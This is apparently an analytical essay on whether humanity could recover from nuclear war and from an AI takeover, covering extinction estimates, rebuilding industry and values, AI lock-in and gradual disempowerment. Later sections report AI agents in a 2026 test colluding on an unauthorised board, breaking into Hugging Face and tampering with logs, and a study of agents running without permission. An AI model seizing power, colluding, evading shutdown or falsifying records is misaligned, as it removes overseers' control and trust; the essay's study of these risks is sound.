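Existing research does not support the claim that a nuclear war would wipe out humanity. In the worst scenario that Xia's team modelled, with no trade and few new foods, more than a billion people still have enough to eat. But The Japan Times reported that Masao Tomonaga, a Nagasaki survivor and physician who is a deputy chair of the UN panel, said its members hoped to show "that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race".

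Grilo has tried to put a number on extinction and arrived at about 6 in a trillion a year between 2025 and 2050. The calculation starts by multiplying three probabilities:

- a 1.31% chance each year that a country explodes a nuclear weapon as an act of war, from a forecasting website;
- a 4.22% chance, if that happens, that the world then produces too little food for everyone, even with good sharing;
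- a 1-in-a-million chance, if that happens, that humanity dies out.

The product is about 5.5 in 10 billion. The second probability comes from a simulation that combines forecasts of how many weapons countries would use, how many would hit cities, and how much soot each would produce. For the soot, Grilo used two estimates, one based on Reisner's work and one on Toon's, which differ by a factor of almost 70.

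Grilo then averages this product with a second estimate, 6 in 100 trillion, which comes from the historical record of deaths in war. The average is a geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers multiplied together:

√(5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴) ≈ 5.9 × 10⁻¹²

Ord's 1-in-1,000 risk from nuclear war over a century is about 1 in 100,000 a year, almost 1.7 million times higher than Grilo's estimate. Ord's figure also covers a collapse from which survivors never recover, so the two estimates don't measure quite the same thing. Averaging with the war record lowers Grilo's estimate by a factor of about 93. The rest of the gap, a factor of about 18,000, comes from Grilo's 1-in-a-million chance of extinction once the world cannot feed everyone.

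Grilo's one-in-a-million chance of extinction is the weakest part of the calculation. It is based on the lifespan of a typical mammal species, about a million years, which implies an average risk of one in a million per year. But most years are ordinary, so using that average here assumes that humans during a worldwide nuclear famine are in no more danger than a typical mammal in a typical year. Luke Oman, a climate scientist who worked with Robock on nuclear winter, guessed that 150 million tonnes of soot would carry a risk of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Grilo considers the two figures compatible because a smaller amount of soot would be less dangerous, but they differ by a factor of 10 to 100.

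Grilo's use of a geometric mean is also open to doubt, because one extremely small estimate can pull the result down a long way. Someone who thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should take the ordinary average, which is about 47 times higher than Grilo's result. The historical record contains no war that could have cooled the whole planet, so it is weak evidence about a war that might.

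| Assumptions | Chance of extinction in a year |
|---|---|
| Grilo's published result | 1 in 170 billion |
| The three probabilities alone, without the war record | 1 in 1.8 billion |
| The same, with Oman's range for the chance of extinction | 1 in 180 million to 1 in 18 million |
| The same, with a 1% chance of extinction | 1 in 180,000 |

The case for a higher figure relies mostly on things the food models leave out. One reviewer of Grilo's post listed the loss of governments, power grids, fuel supplies and financial centres, along with electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions that could disable electronics over a wide area. Countries at war might also release biological weapons. In addition, a model that gives a probability in trillionths is more likely to be badly wrong than slightly off. Even a 1% chance that the true probability of extinction during such a famine is 1%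 would make the annual risk more than 9,000 times Grilo's figure.

Grilo replies that when measurable dangers turn out to be small, people who believe in a large risk tend to turn to dangers that nobody can measure. That is a fair complaint about some arguments, but we understand power grids and fuel supplies fairly well, and losing them would certainly make a famine worse. Grilo is right, though, that none of these failures obviously kills the last survivors. A blackout in Europe would not stop people in New Zealand from farming, or people on a Pacific island from fishing. Extinction requires every such group to die, including the ones with food, and the cold would ease within about a decade.

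It therefore seems reasonable to put the chance that a large nuclear war would directly cause human extinction well below 1%, though putting it at one in a million would take far more confidence than the evidence allows. Rodriguez reached a similar view after studying nuclear winter, saying in 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025) that it was hard even to tell a plausible story in which everyone dies. Rodriguez was still unsure whether a collapse with survivors might be just as bad.

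## Could survivors rebuild an industrial civilisation, and would it be as good?

Whether a nuclear war with survivors becomes an existential catastrophe depends on what they and their descendants rebuild. Two studies by Rodriguez are the fullest attempt to estimate their chances. The first estimates how likely a worldwide collapse is to end in extinction within about a generation. The second deals with a slower failure, in which people survive but never regain industry. Rodriguez defines collapse as nearly all of the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport, communications and government stopping at once for more than six months.

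### Three sizes of collapse

In the first study, Rodriguez worked through three hypothetical disasters and described the chance of extinction in words such as "very unlikely". *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* (Grilo, 2022) gives the numbers Rodriguez attached to those words.

| People killed | People left | Other damage | Example | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
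| 50% | 4 billion | none | a pandemic | below 0.01% |
| 90% | 800 million | ruined infrastructure, severe cooling | a large nuclear war | 1% to 10% |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | ruined infrastructure, severe cooling | a war with nuclear and biological weapons | 10% to 30% |

The second case is closest to the worst nuclear winter that Xia's team modelled, in which about 80% of people die. A 1% to 10% chance of extinction is surprisingly high, given that most of Rodriguez's reasoning points to a lower one. She calls her estimates an upper bound. She counts humanity as lost once no group has more than 100 to 1,000 people, roughly the number needed for healthy genetic diversity, but smaller groups can sometimes recover. The 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

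These are rough guesses. Rodriguez spent two or three hours on whether survivors of the second disaster could farm, and about as long on radiation. The guesses also have large effects on later work. Grilo used them in 2022 to estimate a 0.3% chance that a nuclear war this century would lead to extinction. If that risk is spread evenly over the years, the annual risk is more than six million times the one Grilo later calculated by a different method.

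Rodriguez's main argument for survival is that people would be scattered. If they live in *n* separate groups, and each group has a chance *p* of dying out, then:

chance that every group dies out = *p*ⁿ

Suppose 800 million survivors form 800 groups of a million, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all 800 die out is about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of ten million and the same 99% risk for each, the chance rises to 45%, but Rodriguez finds it implausible that a group of ten million would be almost certain to die out.

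The formula assumes that each group's fate is independent of the others', but Rodriguez accepts that a nuclear winter would hit them all at once. If there is a 1% chance that the cold lasts long enough to starve everyone, the risk of extinction is at least 1%, however many groups there are. The calculation also starts from the number of people alive just after the disaster, although Rodriguez expects hunger and fighting to kill many of them.

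Survivors would also need to know how to live without modern supplies. Trained explorers have often failed at this. More than a hundred men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where Inuit hunters had lived for centuries. But one to two billion people today are subsistence farmers, who already know how to grow food where they live. Rodriguez also checked a popular survival handbook and found nearly all the techniques that would have saved several lost expeditions.

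Other survivors could learn while living on what was left in shops, warehouses and fuel tanks. Dartnell calls this time the "grace period", and its length is very uncertain. In the study, Rodriguez estimates that leftover supplies would last billions of people for several months to a year, but she puts it at a week or two in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, an interview by Wiblin and Harris (2021). Supplies would last far longer for a smaller population, but fewer of its members would know how to restart a power station.

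Rodriguez thinks the chance of extinction exceeds 50% only once the population falls to somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 people. Above that range, the main uncertainty is how far the survivors' descendants would get in rebuilding an industrial civilisation.

### From ten million people to eight billion

Rodriguez expects between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people to live through the famine and violence that follow a severe nuclear winter. Ten million is a reasonable figure to work with, and is also about the number that the Earth could support by hunting and gathering. If their numbers grow by 1% a year, the time they need to reach today's population is:

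years = ln(8 billion ÷ 10 million) ÷ ln(1.01) = 6.685 ÷ 0.00995 ≈ 672

| Growth per year | Years to reach 1 billion | Years to reach 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1,537 | 2,232 |
| 1% | 463 | 672 |
| 2% | 233 | 338 |

The column for one billion matters more because that was roughly the world's population when the Industrial Revolution began. Reaching it would take about 200 to 1,500 years.

Rodriguez's figures for a farming population, given in the interview with Wiblin and Harris, imply growth of nearly 1% a year, which few preindustrial societies kept up for long. But boiling water, digging latrines, washing hands and giving people with diarrhoea a drink of sugar, salt and clean water save many lives and need almost no equipment. Survivors who knew these methods could probably grow that fast, provided they wanted large families.

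### Waiting for a second Industrial Revolution

Rodriguez drafted the second study between October 2019 and April 2020, drawing on conversations with Dartnell and Haydn Belfield, who later wrote a chapter on collapse and recovery for *How Worlds Collapse*. The study starts from the pessimistic assumption that the survivors' descendants lose farming as well as industry and go back to hunting and gathering.

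Farming would probably return, since it arose in several places soon after the climate settled at the end of the last ice age. Industry is harder to predict. The Industrial Revolution may have happened only once because it needed a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture that valued invention, or because it spread from Britain too quickly for anyone else to industrialise independently. Some historians think Rome came close, as did China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127), which had blast furnaces, movable-type printing and water-powered textile machines. Others think both lacked something essential.

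Rodriguez's best guess is that a farming society starting from nothing would take 10,000 years on average to industrialise. If Britain was very lucky to industrialise when it did, the average might be 90,000 years. She then estimated how much faster or slower people living among the remains of an earlier civilisation would industrialise.

| Difference from the first time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
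| Fewer natural resources, but more leftover goods | × 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Knowledge from books and old machines | × 1.1 to 2 |
| Faster population growth | × 1.1 to 3 |
| Surviving institutions and values | × 5 to 10 |
| Hostility to technology | × 0.9 to 1 |
| All of them multiplied together | × 2.7 to 90 |

Dividing 10,000 years by the combined effect gives a wait of about 100 to 3,700 years. Dividing 90,000 gives 1,000 to 33,000.

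The last step was to work out whether a natural disaster, such as an asteroid, might kill everyone first. Rodriguez's results match a standard formula for two events that each have a constant chance of happening every year:

chance that industry returns first = 1 ÷ (1 + annual risk of extinction × average wait)

The genus *Homo* has lasted so long that its natural extinction risk is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year. At that rate, survivors would have a 97% chance of recovering if recovery took 30,000 years on average, and a 99.99% chance if it took 100 years. Those are the two ends of the range Rodriguez published.

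The multiplier for institutions and values is by far the largest, and Rodriguez calls it very speculative. Without it, the wait for recovery grows to between 1,100 and 18,000 years on the best guess, and up to 165,000 on the pessimistic one. The formula still gives at least an 84% chance of recovery, because the model assumes that only extinction can prevent recovery and that other obstacles can only delay it. If there were a 20% chance of a permanent obstacle, the chance of recovery could not be above 80%, however rare asteroids are.

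When Rodriguez published the draft in 2022, she warned that some of it was probably wrong and that she now thought long stagnation somewhat more likely. Her main worry was that severe climate change could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and that temperatures might not return to today's levels for hundreds of thousands of years. She did not give a new probability, but the range of 97% to 99.99% no longer reflects even her own view.

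### Coal, scrap metal and fertiliser

Britain industrialised with coal that miners could reach with picks and simple pumps, and much of the world's easily reached coal is now gone. Dartnell wrote in the magazine *Aeon* in 2015 that an industrial revolution without coal would be "at a minimum, very difficult". The philosopher William MacAskill was more optimistic in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), putting the chance of recovery at roughly 95% with coal and 90% without it.

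Survivors would probably have some coal. Rodriguez points to the North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming, which produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice what Britain mined in 1850. The coal lies close enough to the surface for open-pit mining. The mine would be little help to survivors on the other side of the world, but Australia, where harvests might hold up best, also has large open-pit coal mines.

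The main substitute is charcoal, which is renewable and burns hotter than coal but needs a lot of land. Economic historians often reckon that an acre of managed woodland yields about as much heat each year as a ton of coal. Replacing the coal Britain mined in 1850 would therefore have taken some 50 million acres, almost the whole area of Great Britain. A world of ten or a hundred million people would have plenty of spare forest, so charcoal could fuel its first ironworks. An economy of billions would need dams, wind turbines or deeper mines, because charcoal could not easily supply it.

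Survivors might get metal more easily than earlier societies did, because they could melt down cars and girders instead of finding and smelting ore. They could also salvage parts that are very hard to make, such as the precision metal screw, which took engineers two or three centuries to perfect. Anyone who finds a good one can use it to cut more.

In *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, Arepo (2025) argues that the scrap metal left to survivors would not last. Much of the metal ever refined would corrode into scattered particles within perhaps 500 years, and a couple of centuries of industrial recycling would lose most of the rest. Rodriguez thinks some iron and steel objects could last for thousands of years. The difference matters because a population of ten million growing at 1% a year would take 463 years to reach a billion. If Arepo is right, much of the scrap would be rust by the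 time there were enough people to run a modern steel industry, though smaller workshops could have used it long before.

Fertiliser would be less of a worry at first. Survivors could get nitrogen from manure, potassium from wood ash and phosphorus from crushed bones. Rodriguez thinks that with crop rotation and simple machines, one farmer could feed five other people, as in Britain after its agricultural revolution. Feeding billions would again require mines and a chemical industry.

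So depleted resources would probably slow a first recovery but not prevent it. Rodriguez is much less sure that enough would remain for a civilisation that had already collapsed several times.

### Skills, seeds and animals

Small populations can lose skills. Most pupils are a little worse than their teacher, and in a large population the few who are better keep the skill alive. In a small one, there may be nobody better, so each generation knows slightly less than the last. Anthropologists call this the Tasmanian effect. People on the Torres Islands, in what is now Vanuatu, lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes and could not leave for generations. Even a large population can lose a technique while examples of it survive. For well over a thousand years, Europeans could not make concrete as the Romans had, although the Pantheon was still standing.

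Many books would survive. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, about 700,000 of them in countries that have no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed allies. Rodriguez counts around 80,000 in very dry countries that are unlikely to be involved in a nuclear war, where paper might last for centuries.

James Conant, the president of Harvard, worried about this soon after the first atomic bombs. He asked the university's chief librarian, Keyes Metcalf, about microfilming the most important books and burying copies around the country. Metcalf drew up a plan for 500,000 volumes, or 250 million pages. They dropped the plan, partly because news of it might cause panic and partly because university towns far from any target would probably keep their libraries.

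People can't learn surgery or toolmaking just by reading, though, and Rodriguez lists such skills among the main reasons her conclusions might be wrong. She looked for critical jobs that so few people can do that a collapse might wipe out the skill. Even if 99% of people died, there would still be many chemists with doctorates. She thought some essential trade would be certain to disappear only if around 99.99% died. But no single person knows how to run a power grid, so surviving experts in each part of the job would also have to find each other and work together.

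Seeds seem a smaller problem. Much commercial maize is hybrid and does not breed true, but hundreds of millions of small farmers still save their own seed, and seed banks hold older varieties. The danger is that during the famine, people might eat the grain they would need to plant once the cold eased.

Survivors might eat their draught animals, and an ox or a horse takes years to replace. After the Soviet Union fell and Cuba could no longer rely on imported machines, Cubans spent years breeding oxen to pull their ploughs. They could do this because they already had cattle. Australia and New Zealand have more sheep and cattle than people, so survivors there would be in a good position. Survivors in places with severe famine might have to wait for animals from elsewhere.

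### Would the new civilisation have worse values?

The forum post *Odds of recovering values after collapse?* separates the chance that science, technology and the economy recover from the chance that, once they have, good political systems and values return too. A civilisation that regained only its science, technology and economy would still have suffered *lasting damage*, the share of long-term value lost even if civilisation recovers.

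Two philosophers expect some damage of this kind. Nick Beckstead argued in 2015 that a global catastrophe could stall or reverse social progress, especially if it struck the places most important to that progress, and could weaken open societies relative to authoritarian ones. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that a catastrophe might destroy existing democracies and that they might not come back, because he thinks today's level of democracy owes a good deal to luck. He also expects that the survivors' culture would be less cooperative, trusting, impartial and open to new moral ideas.

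OscarD (2026), in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, examines each of these arguments and finds them too confident. OscarD thinks democracies would probably survive better than other countries. Much depends on the details of the war. In the seven-country scenario that Xia's team used, the bombs fall on five large democracies, but also on Russia and China. Australia and New Zealand, both democracies, might be able to keep farming. They could become some of the strongest countries left if they stayed democratic while rationing food and dealing with refugees.

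OscarD also tried to estimate how much the rise of democracy depended on luck. Using a list of 74 major civilisations, which the AI model Claude compiled and scored, OscarD counted about four places where democracy seems to have arisen independently, in ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois, and Tlaxcala in Mexico. At that rate, if the world broke up into 36 separate societies, there would be an 86% chance of at least one developing some democratic features. This is weak evidence, as OscarD says, because the count depends on what qualifies as a democracy. Even if the estimate is right, one partly democratic society among 36 would be a great loss compared with today. A better argument may be that democracy tends to spread when countries industrialise, whatever their earlier history, though scholars disagree about that and several industrial countries have been dictatorships for decades.

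There is even less evidence on trust and cooperation. Sociologists who study hurricanes and earthquakes find that people mostly help each other and that looting is rare. Rodriguez relies on this research in the interview, but in her first study she points out that people in those disasters could expect outside help, unlike survivors of a global collapse. She expects those survivors to fight over food until there are few enough people for it to go round. Nobody knows how long habits formed in those years would last. Press freedom and judicial independence tend to decline even after ordinary wars.

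OscarD expects a rebuilt civilisation to be democratic, with values about as good as today's, but agrees with MacAskill that it would on average be less democratic than today's world, because today's world is unusually democratic. It seems reasonable to expect some lasting damage, without much confidence about its size.

This dispute also bears on how likely industry is to return quickly. Rodriguez's shorter estimates of recovery time depend on property rights, honest government and respect for the scientific method surviving the collapse. If these did not survive, recovery would be slower and the resulting society would probably be worse.

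### Facing the same dangers again

A rebuilt industrial civilisation would eventually be able to make nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and powerful AI. Several writers have therefore modelled the future as a series of stages that a civilisation can pass through more than once. *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* includes extinction, a preindustrial stage, an industrial stage before anyone has weapons that could bring civilisation down, and a dangerous period once people have them. A civilisation can get through that period or fall back to an earlier stage.

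A simple version shows how such models work. Let *s* be the chance that a civilisation gets through the dangerous period, *c* the chance that it collapses instead, and *r* the chance that it recovers from a collapse. If those chances are the same every time, then:

chance of getting through eventually = *s* ÷ (1 − *c* × *r*)

If *s* is 60%, *c* is 30% and *r* is 90%, the chance is 82%. For a civilisation that has just collapsed, it is 90% of that, or 74%. A collapse would then reduce humanity's long-term prospects by a tenth, which is the chance of never recovering. Many people who compare these risks seem to reason roughly this way, which assumes that a second attempt would have the same odds as the first.

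Arepo's model drops that assumption. In the model, the dangerous period starts in 1945 and ends when people can settle other star systems, after which no single disaster is likely to destroy everyone. If the risk of collapse is *h* a year and the dangerous period has *N* years left, the chance of getting through it without a collapse is (1 − *h*)ᴺ. One of Arepo's estimates for the whole period is 155 years, of which 80 have passed. A rebuilt civilisation would have to go through the dangerous period again from the beginning, and scarcer resources might slow its progress and prolong the danger.

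| | 0.1% risk a year | 0.3% risk a year | 1.6% risk a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's civilisation, with 75 years left | 93% | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilt, progress as fast as before | 86% | 63% | 8% |
| Rebuilt, progress 1.4 times slower | 80% | 52% | 3% |
| Rebuilt, progress 4 times slower | 54% | 16% | almost 0 |
| Rebuilt, progress 16 times slower | 8% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The second row uses Arepo's formula but assumes no shortage of resources, so it shows only the effect of having to live through the danger again. With a risk of 0.3% a year, even a complete recovery would restore only about four-fifths of today's odds. The lower rows depend on how much slower progress would be, which Arepo admits is hard to estimate even to within a factor of ten. The most extreme rows look unlikely for a first recovery, when scrap metal and old books would still be useful. Arepo replies that this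 help is small compared with the growing cost of extracting resources, but that argument is stronger for a fourth or fifth civilisation than for a second.

Other models also give resources a large role, partly because their creators built them that way. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates ten possible futures over 1,000 years. In one, a competitive and loosely regulated world starts with 700 units of resources and uses 1.5 a year, so it collapses after about 467 years unless something else brings it down sooner. It keeps 30% of its technology and lies dormant for about 70 years. Then it restarts with only 70 units, which last 47 years.

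Across the ten futures, civilisation was active for between 38% and 100% of the time. The results depended most on how fast people used up resources and how much of them came back after a collapse. But Blanco and colleagues chose these values to fit their scenarios rather than from observation. Every collapse in the model ends in recovery after a delay, so the model provides no evidence about whether a real civilisation would recover.

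A weakness of Arepo's table is that it assumes the same risk every year. If most of the danger lies in the next few decades, when AI may become far more capable than people, reliving the equivalent of 1945 to 2025 would add little to the total risk. The rebuilt civilisation would still have to develop AI safely, as today's does.

Survivors might handle dangerous technologies more carefully, having seen what they can do. MacAskill thinks this effect is real but limited, and notes that the world is not much better prepared for a pandemic now than it was before COVID-19. A civilisation that took 500 years to rebuild would know about the war only from books. Its engineers might also use surviving books to develop nuclear weapons or engineered viruses sooner after industrialising than ours did, leaving less time to create treaties and safeguards.

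The rebuilt civilisation's values would matter most when it developed powerful AI. OscarD is fairly optimistic about values in the long run, but says that bad values at that point could become permanent. A society might be harsh and authoritarian for only a century after it recovered. But if it built advanced AI during that century, the AI could take on those values and lock them in. A global dictatorship might also make itself permanent before democracy had time to return.

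## How permanent would an AI takeover be?

Most of the recoveries described so far began once the harm had stopped. The bombing ended, the fires burned out, and even the cold of a nuclear winter would ease within about a decade. Where the harm continued, as in the parts of Laos that are still full of unexploded bombs, people recovered more slowly or not at all. After a successful AI takeover, the AI would still be there and could react to whatever people did about it.

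Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and contain but isn't trying to spread. The AI systems that worry Carlsmith can make and carry out plans, understand what power over people would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, persuasion or military strategy. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and less interference, so a system with the wrong goals could have reason to take power and keep it, whatever those goals were.

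The chance of recovery after a nuclear war depends on whether survivors have things like seeds, coal and skills, while after an AI takeover it would depend on whether people could defeat the ruling AI. That AI would have reason to stop them from raising an army, shutting down data centres or building a rival AI, and it could do so most easily while those efforts were still small.

Not every AI system that took over would want to keep power. Carlsmith notes that a system with only short-term goals is more likely to give up power once it has finished using it. A system that did want to stay in power might still fail to, depending on the kind of takeover.

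### Extinction, or survival without power

Extinction is the simplest case, because nobody would be left to recover. A nuclear war would probably not cause it, since people live in so many scattered places. But an AI system could search for surviving groups, so a remote island would offer much less protection from it than from a famine after a nuclear war.

The system would still need a reason to keep looking for survivors. Carlsmith thinks it could have one without hating anyone, because people might threaten its plans or compete with it for resources. It could also kill people through indifference, by taking the land and energy they need to grow food. But a few thousand people fishing in the Pacific would hardly threaten it or compete with it, and hunting them down would take effort, so a takeover could easily stop short of extinction.

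In that case people would survive, perhaps in comfort, but would be unable to overrule the AI systems. The systems would be strong enough to keep it that way even if the human population grew. Similarly, the Aztec state never returned, even after Mexico's population recovered to its pre-conquest level.

The ruling power doesn't have to be a single system, either. Carlsmith points out that no one person or government rules the world today, yet chimpanzees have no say in how it is run. If several AI systems competed for power, some might look for human allies, which could give people a chance to regain power. But the systems might also fight each other with as little regard for people as armies usually have for wildlife.

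### Losing influence a little at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI system seizing power. It starts from the idea that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. For over a century, about 60% of American output has gone to pay for labour. States need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. If AI systems could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that kept people in charge would lose out to those that didn't. People might keep their votes and even grow richer, while having less and less effect on what happened.

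Kulveit and colleagues call this outcome relative disempowerment. In a worse version, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can no longer afford necessities, even though the economy is booming.

Either state would be hard to reverse because people would have lost their means of putting pressure on anyone. For example, a strike does nothing to a company without workers. Some remedies would deepen the dependence. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, citizens would be safe from poverty, but the government would gain power over them because they would depend on its payments while it no longer depended on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss of influence "effectively irreversible" and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

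Their closest real example is the oil state, whose government can ignore its citizens because it does not depend on their taxes. But Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish having little influence from having little chance of regaining it, and oil states are evidence only of the first. Iran's government was living largely on oil revenue when a revolution overthrew the shah in 1979. Strikes by oil workers helped bring him down because the government still needed people to produce the oil. The case for irreversibility depends on a future in which production no longer needs human workers.

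Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies notice what is happening to them, and people who stand to lose their jobs and influence usually organise. Countries might also adopt AI at very different speeds. The trend could then split, stall or reverse, and Jedlička expects serious social conflict over AI before it comes close to displacing everyone.

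Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to sway governments and public opinion. A slow decline gives people years to react, but there may never be a single event alarming enough to make them do so. If they wait until the economy and the police can run without them, Jedlička's conflict might come too late.

### A few people ruling through machines

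A dictatorship that governed through AI could last as long as an AI takeover, though it would not count as one here because people would still be in charge. Soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, or can join it, and every ruler has had to keep enough of them loyal. Kulveit and colleagues point out that automated forces would remove this check, and that AI surveillance could let a government break up protests before they grew.

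The rulers themselves would be the weak point, because they would grow old, quarrel over the succession and perhaps change their minds, and they would have to trust that their machines were obeying them. A group that wanted its rule to outlast its members would need to hand its goals over to AI systems. Like an AI that had taken power for itself, it would then have to find a way to keep those goals unchanged for a very long time.

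### Could goals survive for thousands of years?

Holden Karnofsky included lock-in in his series of essays on why this could be the most important century in history, then named it as one of the series' weakest points. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on the blog Cold Takes, he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He had only some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel to support it, and no in-depth technical report.

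In a later and fuller account, *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman argue that an institution run by advanced AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps much longer, if it started with most of the world's economic and military power. Human institutions drift because founders die and their successors reinterpret their goals. An AI system does not age, and it could store its original version and consult it whenever there was doubt. AI systems could also do the work of officials, engineers and guards, so the institution would not need the cooperation of people who might come to disagree with it.

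Digital storage can also preserve information with almost no errors. Suppose a system keeps three copies of its goals, compares them every year and restores any copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy has an independent chance *p* of becoming corrupted during the year, then:

chance that most copies are corrupt = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

With *p* at 1%, that is about 1 in 3,400, and extra copies reduce it very quickly.

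| Copies | Chance that most are corrupt in a given year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 3 million |
| 9 | 1 in 80 million |

Scattered copies of an AI protect its goal for the same reason that scattered groups protect humanity from extinction. In both cases, the calculation fails if a single cause can affect them all at once, such as a flaw shared by every copy.

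Storing a goal preserves its content, but the world around it still changes. A system that never changed would eventually fall behind any rival that improved. One that built better successors would have to make sure they shared its goals, a problem that human developers have not solved for their own AI systems. As an example of the difficulty, Carlsmith says that developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it only to avoid the lies they can detect. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that enough investment would make it possible to build institutions that reliably pursue a chosen goal. A very capable AI might well manage it, but nobody has shown that it can be done.

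The table shows how secure a regime would have to be to last, assuming that its chance of losing power is the same every year. Arepo's model makes the same assumption about the chance of collapse.

| Chance of losing power each year | Still in power after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
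| 0.0001% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year would be more secure than most modern dictatorships, yet it would almost certainly fall within a thousand years. A thousand years is well within Rodriguez's range of 100 to 3,700 years for survivors of a collapse to industrialise again. So a takeover could seem total to everyone living under it and still last no longer than the recovery from a nuclear war.

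A regime would be permanent only if its yearly risk of losing power kept falling. MacAskill calls one way this might happen "lock-in escape velocity". Each temporary hold on power lasts long enough for the regime to secure a firmer one, much as a person might live long enough to benefit from the next medical advance. An AI system with an initial advantage of only a few years could use it to automate its supply chains, then use the extra time this gave it to remove its remaining rivals.

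### Why earlier regimes fell

Many rulers have wrongly claimed that their rule would be permanent. The Nazis' thousand-year Reich lasted 12 years, and the Soviet Union lasted 69. These cases are limited evidence that rule by AI would end too, because many of the things that brought down earlier regimes would not apply to it in the same way.

| What helped to end the regime | Example | Could it end rule by AI? |
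|---|---|---|
| The ruler died | Spain after Franco's death in 1975 | Probably not, since software does not age |
| Soldiers changed sides | Romania in December 1989 | Only while the security forces are human |
| Workers went on strike | Iran in 1978 and 1979 | Only while the AI needs their work |
| A foreign army invaded | Nazi Germany in 1945 | Only if a rival power survives |
| Leaders loosened their own grip | the Soviet Union under Gorbachev | Possibly, if the system's goals changed or it had no further use for power |

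Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that past societies depended on people, however badly they treated them. This dependence left people with some influence, and societies that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. The historical record is therefore a good guide to AI rule only if that rule still depends on people.

However, AI rule might have its own weaknesses. A world run by many copies of one system could fail everywhere for the same reason, which no human empire ever did. The likelihood of this is hard to estimate because nobody has seen such a government operate.

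### AI systems still depend on human industry

People build the multibillion-dollar factories that make chips for AI systems, mine the metals, operate most of the power stations and repair the power lines. An AI system that crippled human industry before it could replace that industry would soon lose the hardware it ran on. As long as AI systems depend on this work, people could reverse a takeover by refusing to do it, provided enough of them refused together.

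Carlsmith treats this dependence as a real but temporary constraint. A system could pay or persuade people to work for it. By the time AI is capable of a takeover, businesses may also have automated much more of the economy for their own reasons. A takeover would be much harder to undo in a world of automated mines and factories than in today's world.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think people would have no chance against a superintelligence. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare this to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. Kraus (2025) replies in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that intelligence is not the same as power. Even a brilliant system might need slow experiments before it could build new weapons. It would also face billions of people and perhaps billions of other capable AI agents. Yudkowsky and Soares answer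 that those agents might collude against humanity. Kraus thinks developers could prevent widespread collusion without making every agent perfectly trustworthy.

Kraus also doubts that the world would be as passive as it is in the book. The book's takeover story begins with a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. In the story, there is no meaningful AI regulation, and intelligence agencies blame human hackers when the system attacks computer networks. In reality, investigators have already traced a large cyberattack to AI agents.

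### The Hugging Face break-in

That attack took place in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents running in separate environments had been using an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Their main motive seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

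OpenAI's loss of control over these agents was temporary. Before the end of August, researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened, and METR had published their findings. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also called on AI companies to record such incidents and investigate the worst of them, ideally with independent researchers. Carlsmith had expected contained failures to lead to new rules and safer practices, and METR's proposal is a step of that kind.

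The incident provides less evidence about whether people could reverse a takeover. The agents appear to have been seeking information about a test, so nobody had to dislodge an opponent determined to stay in power. Greenblatt reports that some agents had also tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were not genuine. People may therefore not always be able to rely on the records to work out what went wrong.

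A few months earlier, METR had asked the more direct question of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI could start running without permission and keep going. It had access to the companies' most capable internal models. According to URIBurner's summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, the agents plausibly could have started on a small scale, but could not have made themselves highly robust against people actively trying to shut them down. So in early 2026 people could probably have stopped them. The finding applies only to the models of that time, and METR left out indirect ways in which AI might weaken human control and make a later takeover easier.

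### Will early failures be enough of a warning?

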